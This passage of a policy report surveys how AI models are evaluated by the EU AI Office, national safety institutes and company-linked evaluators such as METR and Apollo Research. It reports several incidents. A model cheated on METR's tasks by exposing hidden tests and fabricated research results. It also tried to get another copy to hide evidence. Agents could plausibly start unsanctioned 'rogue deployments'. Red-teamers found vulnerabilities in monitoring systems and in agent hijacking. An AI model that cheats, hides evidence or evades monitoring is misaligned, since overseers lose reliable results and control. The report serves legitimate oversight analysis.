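The AI Act does not guarantee the AI Office any time with a model before release, and the Office has no clear right to demand access to a prototype if it falls outside the Act. The interim measures suggest that the Commission thinks it can block a launch, but it would first need evidence that the provider had broken the law. Without access to the model, that evidence would have to come from documents, whistleblowers or earlier versions.

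The procedure is also slow compared with model releases. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and the Commission received answers to its detailed questions about four months later. In the meantime, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Even a thorough evaluation may therefore describe a model that customers have already replaced. It could still serve as evidence for a fine or help determine what the provider must do differently next time.

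European law doesn't solve the problem of American export controls either. A ban on sales in Europe, like one in Britain, has no effect on a model that isn't for sale there. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US government's orders, and an anonymous EU official admitted that this could happen again.

### Compulsion and cooperation

Compulsory access may make companies less helpful. A developer that works with AISI can expect advice on its safeguards and no penalty, while anything it tells the AI Office could become evidence for a fine. Its lawyers will want it to answer only what it is asked. That would hurt elicitation, because the Commission can demand weights and documents, but it is much harder to compel an engineer to mention a prompt or tool that improves the model's performance.

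Europe's wait for Mythos is weak evidence for this view. AISI received Mythos Preview in April without any legal power, but the Commission couldn't compel access until August, and American export controls also contributed to the delay. The case shows that voluntary access can leave some governments waiting while others have a model, but it reveals little about the effect of compulsion.

The 2026 requests are slightly better evidence for the other side. If Euronews is right that the companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient, the Commission had not obtained the information it needed through goodwill. Both companies answered the formal questions within weeks, but the public doesn't know how complete their answers were, so the speed alone doesn't show that compulsion worked.

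The Act also allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests information, access or corrective measures, and the Commission can make a provider's own commitments binding. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The risk is that dialogue goes on too long, especially when the US president accuses Europe of "robbing" American companies, as he did after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law.

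OpenAI and Anthropic will probably be the first real test of the fear that enforcement drives developers away. The Commission has been in close contact with both companies about its new testing environments, and Bloomberg reports that it is preparing to open proceedings against them. If the companies keep helping with the environments once the proceedings begin, that fear will look much weaker.

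## Institutes in Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia

Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia all have public AI safety institutes, but none matches AISI in staff and regular funding, and none is a regulator like the EU AI Office. Their governments built them mostly from existing bodies, such as a university centre, a state laboratory, a research funder or a ministry.

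| Country | Host | Year | Staff or money | Basis | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | 2024 | S$50 million for the whole centre, from October 2022 | Government designation | Research on testing, including in several languages |
| Japan | Secretariat in IPA, a government IT agency | 2024 | About 30 staff; ¥8.8 billion in extra funds for fiscal 2025 | Government strategy | Guides and an open-source testing tool |
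| South Korea | ETRI, a state research institute | 2024 | 8 staff at launch, about 30 planned | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | Research on risks and evaluation |
| Canada | Federal industry department, with a research programme at CIFAR | 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Government programme | Research grants |
| France | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | 2025 | – | Government decision, no separate legal entity | Coordinating state laboratories |
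| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | 2025 (announced) | A$29.9 million over four years | National AI Plan | Advice to government and regulators |

The figures are hard to compare. Singapore's grant predates its institute and covers research on "trust technologies" in general, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported the Korean staff numbers at the launch. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* puts Australian funding at A$3.5 million for the first financial year and AISI's annual budget at A$120 million, about 34 times as much.

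### Inside a ministry

A ministry can set up an institute quickly because it already has offices, secure computers and staff with security clearances. Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025. In an interview published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, said he wanted it running by early 2026 "in the heart of government". Kate Conroy, who had led AI work in the Royal Australian Air Force, was one of the first senior appointments. The institute tests new models and applications, helps regulators respond to risks and promotes Australia's interests in international governance, according to its *About us* page.

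The drawback is that the institute reports to a minister who is also responsible for promoting industry. Ayres told a Senate committee that he had no doubts about his department's capacity to give him "frank and fearless advice", but that capacity doesn't oblige him to publish the advice. In the same hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked why the government had not publicly announced Conroy's appointment.

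Outsiders can also get information through freedom-of-information requests. In response to one, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released papers that include the institute's establishment plan, with some passages removed. But these requests take time, and governments can usually withhold material about security or foreign relations, which would include many test results.

### Inside a laboratory or university

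South Korea placed its institute under the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which initially lent it eight people. This gave the institute working engineers from the first day but left it dependent on ETRI for staff, and Asia Business Daily reported that it had too few people for international cooperation. The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, said it was not a regulatory agency and would not let safety rules become obstacles for companies.

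The Korean institute has the clearest legal basis of the six. It opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Article 12 of the Act, in the translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), is devoted to the institute. Abolishing it would be harder than renaming an office like the US centre. The Act gives the institute the job of researching and analysing risks, but does not make it an enforcement body.

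Singapore designated an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as its institute. The centre leads the research, while the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government board, handles digital policy, according to Singapore AISI's *About us*. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists the initial areas as testing, safe model design, content assurance, and governance.

A university can offer researchers an academic career and the freedom to publish, which a ministry seldom can. Classified work is probably harder on a campus, where many researchers come from abroad and may not qualify for a security clearance. Singapore's institute is also only partly independent of government, since IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre.

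### A secretariat for existing laboratories

France announced its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 without creating a new legal entity. INESIA coordinates the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security leads it with the economy ministry. Security clearances should be less of a problem than in Singapore, because the secretariat and ANSSI already handle state secrets.

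Japan's institute, J-AISI, coordinates on a larger scale, with twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technology bodies taking part, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). A council led by Japan's Cabinet Office reviews government policy, and a committee chaired by the institute's director reviews its projects. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo. This is less of a conflict of interest than a job at an AI developer would be, but J-AISI's guidance presumably affects Sompo.

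Coordination let Japan start quickly. J-AISI's deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, said in Mynavi News' *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026) that the institute opened about six weeks after the prime minister announced it. Coordination also caused problems later. Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls J-AISI a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information policies, and says that its layers of governance make it slow to respond.

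Japan's Cabinet Office finds in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) that J-AISI has not managed to lead the national laboratories and merely uses their results. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese language models safer, and J-AISI then gave it to other countries under its own name. A laboratory has little reason to put its best people on such work if another body gets the credit. The Cabinet Office now wants a structure in which working with J-AISI helps a researcher's career.

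### Grants through an existing funder

Canada put C$27 million of its institute's budget into a research programme at CIFAR, an established research organisation (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). The programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). A call for projects in the social sciences and humanities offered grants of up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years (CIFAR, 2025).

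This arrangement largely avoids the recruitment problem, because the researchers keep their university jobs. It also puts some distance between ministers and the research. CIFAR announced that a scientific committee would guide the programme, with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes.

But a grant is a poor way to test a particular model before release. Several generations of models will come out during a two-year project, and a professor with C$70,000 is unlikely to get the confidential access that developers give AISI. Canada's programme can improve the science of testing, but to test new models before release, the government needs permanent staff it can assign within days.

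The programme initially focused on known and emerging risks and left aside the long-term risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. In February 2026 it added four projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, as part of a fund led by AISI. The projects cost C$1 million in total, and each receives up to C$165,000 a year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

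### Japan's money and its shortage of staff

Japan shows that money alone doesn't make a small institute resemble AISI. The Cabinet Office lists supplementary budgets for J-AISI of ¥380 million in fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion in fiscal 2025, about 23 times as much. At the Cabinet Office's rate of ¥200 to the pound, ¥8.8 billion is £44 million, or two-thirds of AISI's annual funding. This comparison somewhat overstates J-AISI's funding, because supplementary budgets are one-off and part of the 2025 budget pays for outside research on robots.

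J-AISI had 31 staff in April 2026, including people who also had jobs elsewhere. Its new funding came to about ¥284 million per person. In December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had called for 200 staff, as in Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets lower targets of 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

To reach 60 staff, the government has asked ministries to lend officials to J-AISI for one or two years, and 13 posts are under discussion. Three would work on security and defence, and the Cabinet Office plans to use Japan's security clearance system to protect the information they handle. Seconded officials know how government works, but few will be experts in machine learning, and they will leave at about the time they have learnt the job. J-AISI says limits on civil service pay make it hard to recruit. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party has proposed letting it pay more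 than the civil service.

Much of the money will therefore go to contractors. Under the economy ministry's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), one part will pass from the Cabinet Office through the ministry to J-AISI, and then to private companies that will develop tools and test data. Contracts are the fastest way to spend a large one-off budget, but they leave much of the expertise with the contractors, and J-AISI still needs enough skilled staff to judge what it has bought.

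The Cabinet Office wants Japan to combine British and American in-house testing, the European use of market rules, and the open-source and research communities of Singapore, Canada and South Korea. This is very ambitious for an institute of J-AISI's size. In July 2026, after the launch of Claude Mythos, the cabinet called for significantly stronger capabilities at J-AISI, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*.

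### How to use a Japanese testing guide

J-AISI's best-known outputs are two guides for companies that build or provide AI systems, one on what to evaluate and one on red-teaming. The evaluation guide lists ten perspectives, including harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. A tester has to decide what each one means for a particular product, write test questions, run them and judge the answers.

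Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that tells patients in Japanese how to prepare for an operation. To test for misinformation, a tester could ask whether to stop taking a blood thinner and have a doctor mark the answers. To test privacy, the tester could pose as a relative and ask about another patient. If the chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 300 representative questions, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 1 per cent (3/300, as in the Heron example). If patients ask 10,000 questions a month, up to 100 answers a month could be dangerous. The hospital would then have to run more tests or have a nurse check the riskiest answers.

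J-AISI tried the method in its red-teaming guide on a prototype AI system and added the detailed procedures and reports to version 1.10 in March 2025, so that companies could follow a worked example.

Many companies found the guides hard to apply because writing good test questions takes expertise. In September 2025, J-AISI therefore released a free tool that turns the guides into ready-made tests companies can adapt, along with its source code and datasets. According to the Cabinet Office, NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks for harmful output, and J-AISI published it under its own name.

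About ten companies joined a task force in October 2025 to compare the tool with problems in their own businesses, and about 100 people attended a public meeting in February 2026. J-AISI plans to use their comments to improve the tool from fiscal 2026. The turnout shows some interest from industry, but the institute's annual report does not give the number of systems companies have tested with the tool or the number of faults they fixed as a result. Those figures would be better evidence that the tool makes products safer.

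### Bilateral agreements

Institutes that lack the resources to do everything can share work with a partner. The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (Akinai, 2026). The Korean side presented its work on multimodal red-teaming (attacking systems that handle images or sound as well as text). The United States has also signed memoranda with both countries, and Japan's Cabinet Office links these memoranda to the development of industry standards.

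Britain made bilateral agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026. Partners can usually share test methods, software and training easily under such agreements, and these could save an institute with Australia's budget years of work. Unreleased models are harder to share. Developers lend them to AISI on confidential terms, so AISI would need the developer's consent to pass one on, and possibly the US government's as well after the September dispute. Confidentiality also limits which unpublished findings AISI can share.

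A small institute can approach developers directly. In October 2025 J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic to share information about evaluations and develop tests together. The Cabinet Office plans to use such memoranda to evaluate companies' new products for possible misuse, but J-AISI first has to build the facilities for this.

### Whether small institutes duplicate larger ones

AISI has far more staff than any of the six institutes and publishes its testing software for free. Australia and South Korea could read AISI's reports and run its tests, so it is reasonable to question whether each should pay for its own institute.

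Small institutes can test things that larger ones neglect, especially local languages and finished applications. Filters and refusal training that work in English may fail in Japanese or Korean, and a translated English test will miss some local insults, scams and legal rules. The Cabinet Office plans to spend some of the ¥8.8 billion on methods for checking the safety of output in Japanese, and the International Network's joint exercises have also covered several languages. J-AISI's working groups on healthcare, robotics, data quality and certification have brought in more than 30 organisations. AISI would be unlikely to test a Japanese hospital's chatbot, and the hospital could not use AISI's results on a model's hacking skills to judge whether the chatbot gives safe advice.

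J-AISI has also tried to reduce duplication between countries' rules. Its first publication compared NIST's risk management framework with Japan's guidelines for business, so that a company following one could see how it corresponds to the other.

This answer is much weaker for some of J-AISI's other work, such as its guide to the role of a chief AI officer, which is neither a test in Japanese nor a test of an application. The Cabinet Office itself concluded that J-AISI had produced only guides for companies because it lacked staff and money.

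Duplication will become a bigger issue if Japan carries out its plans to test frontier models. The Liberal Democratic Party wants the world's developers to commission J-AISI to test their models before release, and the roadmap includes tests for help with chemical and biological weapons by fiscal 2028. AISI and the US centre already run such tests. Testing by another institute has some value, particularly since a government can suddenly lose access to models, as happened in September. But a small institute would gain more by repeating a few of AISI's tests to check the results than by building a complete set of its own.

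No institute has enough staff to test every application. In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit private companies that test AI systems. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* describes it as the first of its kind in Asia. Accreditation lets a small public body set the standard while private companies do most of the testing. But customers usually pay the testers and may prefer ones that find few faults, so Singapore will need to check the testers' work after accrediting them.

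## Evaluation run or paid for by AI companies

AI companies test their own models before release and let a few outside evaluators examine them. Some of these evaluators charge a fee and others refuse payment, but nearly all depend on the developer for access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies. The private group with the best access now probably sees more of a developer's work than any public institute does, but on terms the developer has agreed to.

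### Tests by the developer's own staff

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, including the tests behind its conclusions. The developer chooses and pays for the tests, runs most of them with its own staff, and decides what to publish.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, the day the model launched. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, child safety, political bias and the model's conduct as an agent. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, and gave it the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1.

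Anthropic included some unflattering results, which a company that wanted only advertising would have left out. In agent tests without the extra safeguards of the finished product, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In long conversations, it handled the topic of biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it handled surveillance and influence operations worse.

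Readers still can't tell what else Anthropic left out. The company also both sets its risk thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. For automated research, it asked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development. It concluded from internal measures, which outsiders can't repeat, that this had not happened.

Anthropic added that external testing was consistent with this judgement. The evaluator METR had tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks. It had API access for 10 business days, half the time that the EU code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. METR (2026) wrote in its summary that it had not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. "Consistent" is therefore accurate, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that METR had checked the threshold. METR drafted the summary without pay, Anthropic could review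 and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

### METR, Apollo Research and Irregular

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that spun off from the Alignment Research Center in 2023. It mainly studies how much AI agents can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests hacking abilities. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named all three as outside testers and reported that assessors had received early versions and final candidates of its o3 model.

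According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing, and the payment doesn't depend on the result. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free tokens. METR also turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is nearly five times the US centre's budget for the year, though the commitments may cover several years.

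METR doesn't need developers' money, but it can't test an unreleased GPT or Claude model unless the developer gives it access. Developers took part in 12 of the 15 evaluations METR lists since 2023. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

METR depends on developers for access but has still criticised them. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had drawn on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

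Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents in use inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR noted that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it stated otherwise in the report.

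Evaluators can test a company's defences as well as its models. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published that work in March. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it had carried out with someone from the non-profit Redwood Research.

### How METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

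OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and METR published its evaluation the same day. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, using a success rate of 50 per cent where AISI's headline figure uses 80. METR sets a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as explained in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It then fits a curve of roughly this form to the results, where t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

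P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its probability of success is one half. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the hard part was deciding what counted as a success, because the model cheated. It hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

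| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The way a tester counts cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50 per cent if the tester discards those attempts, and 70 per cent if the tester counts cheating as success. On these tasks alone, its 50 per cent time horizon would be below, exactly or above 20 hours, respectively.

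Discarding the attempts affected the estimate by leaving METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to it. If the model also cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't solve honestly, discarding those attempts would remove failures and make the estimated horizon too long. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is between five and six years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants to know how much work the model will do without cheating. It can understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can get a passing mark by any means, which is somewhat useful to anyone worried about hacking but reveals little about the model's ability to do research. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Sol would have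 been about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours, but far ahead of both at 270 hours.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak for an independent test, because the scores came from the developer and relying on the trend means assuming that a new model will resemble its predecessors.

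OpenAI released its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) the same day, and R&D World reports that the card acknowledges both cheating and fabricated research results. METR found the open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. That inference is fairly weak, because a company that catches clumsy cheating may still miss a model that hides its intentions well, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to make another copy of the model conceal evidence. METR acknowledged that if later models misbehaved less, they might only have learnt to avoid detection, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

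METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Both sides informally understood that the review was meant to check for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

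Measurement was no easier by November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also includes the phrase "getting harder to measure".

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

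Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty directly. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter that opposes this kind of commercial tie and calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Faculty may do excellent work, but a critical report could cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee.

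The companies initially wanted more control over publication than Amodei's pledge suggested. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the embedded teams at work, and another was to bar evaluators from working for a competitor at the same time. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

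Ten days later Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture details. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

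METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that groups at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

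METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is a "high-access" study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

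This is better than a system card because readers know that the developer did not write it and that evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement, which is harder than usual here because METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

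| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader test of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
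| Goodfire | Analysing model internals to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so, which at least lets the public know.

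In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Goodfire's work looks more like a contractor's than an auditor's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project was narrower than METR had proposed.

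Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms that Apollo and OpenAI published support much of the article's criticism.

OpenAI had also dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor, which would weaken one of the main advantages an assessor has from working inside the company.

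The agreements may be a first step. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI plans a longer engagement with Transluce in early 2027 and has publicly said more embedded assessments will follow. None of the four firms had yet had time to deliver the work they agreed to in November.

### From a voluntary accord to state audit rules

OpenAI presented its agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

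The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories also did not specify how an evaluator should work, so a company could plausibly satisfy the accord with an arrangement like either METR's access at Anthropic or Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI.

Illinois SB 315 requires the largest frontier developers to undergo independent audits. Its value will depend on whether the auditors examine more than a developer's compliance with its own safety policy.

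California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal more with the people who do the checking. Under an early version of SB 813, from 2025, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would give developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier, so the state would have to supervise certifiers closely. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would make AI auditors enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report auditors' misconduct. It would not itself require any company to have an audit. Rules for auditors complement audit requirements, which achieve little if a company can hire an auditor who is unqualified or not independent.

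### Graded audits and an industry-led body

Miles Brundage's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), wants audits to come with a label showing how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". These range from a time-limited audit, in which the auditor has to trust much of the information the company provides, to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

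The levels grade how thorough the audit is, not how safe the company is, so a high-level audit could still find terrible practices that a superficial one could miss. Labeling METR's ten days of testing with a level would have shown readers of the Opus 5.5 system card that it justified less confidence than months of employee-level access. The highest level is a distant goal, because an audit at that level would have to detect whether a company was hiding a model or falsifying its records.

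Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-led body. Such a body could spare each developer from negotiating separately with each evaluator and stop companies from choosing whichever evaluator has the easiest test. American stockbrokers finance a similar body, FINRA, which examines and disciplines them, but a government agency supervises FINRA and can overrule it. Without such a supervisor, an AI body would get both its money and its authority from the companies it judged.

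The industry already has a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on outside assessment. It acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that its member companies differ in aims and approaches. Common standards would help much more with these differences than with the shortage of capable assessors.

### Public, outside and internal evaluators compared

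| | Public institute | Outside evaluator | Developer's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By agreement in Britain and the United States, by law in the EU | From ten days with an interface to employee-level access | Potentially everything, including training data and weights |
| Money | Taxes | Donations, grants, developers' fees or free computing | The developer |
| Expertise | Strong at AISI and the US centre, thinner elsewhere | Strong but specialised, in few organisations | Best knowledge of the particular model |
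| Classified knowledge | Available through security agencies | Usually none | Usually none |
| Conflict of interest | Political pressure, industrial policy and reliance on goodwill | Need for future access, sometimes other business with the developer | Salaries and shares depend on the developer |
| Speed | Slow if access or approval is late | Slow to negotiate, quick once inside | Can test during training and fix faults at once |
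| Publication | The institute decides, within secrecy rules and political limits | The developer can usually remove confidential material and sometimes approves the text | The developer decides |

The public institutes' clearest advantage is their access to classified knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum itself suggests that outside assessment can be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise.

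The US centre has also found vulnerabilities, although Transformer reported that recent system cards credit AISI, and not the centre, with such findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the centre with finding two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. The centre's testers at first thought that an attacker couldn't exploit the vulnerabilities, but then combined them with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

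No evaluator has solved the scientific problems of testing. Better access gives an evaluator more evidence, but it doesn't make a test realistic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make a test's results informative outside its specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more as testers move from a single model to systems of many agents.

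### The case for company-led evaluation

Much of what evaluators need to study happens long before release. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release, for instance if one escapes control during internal use. A public institute that receives a finished model for a week will miss what happened earlier. The developer's staff can test every version during training, see what changed when a problem appeared and correct the problem the same day.

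They also have power that AISI and the US centre lack. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that the committee, which is part of the company's own governance, has twice formally requested a delay to a model's release and that the company did not resist. His testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that is critical of OpenAI's governance and has no obvious reason to flatter it. The group adds that outsiders don't know when or why the committee made these requests.

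Companies can also bring in outside specialists quickly, without waiting for legislation. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. If Anthropic had waited for Congress to act, METR would probably still not be working inside the company. A compulsory scheme might also make companies less forthcoming, and the EU AI Office already faces that risk.

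The companies' concern for secrecy is also partly justified. An embedded evaluator may learn training methods worth billions of dollars to a rival, and attackers target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the same month that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. Admitting a few trusted groups on careful terms is safer than giving many inspectors access at once.

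### The case against it

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can refuse it access the next year, and this can put pressure on evaluators even if the developer never threatens it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". After investigating OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, though they stood by their findings.

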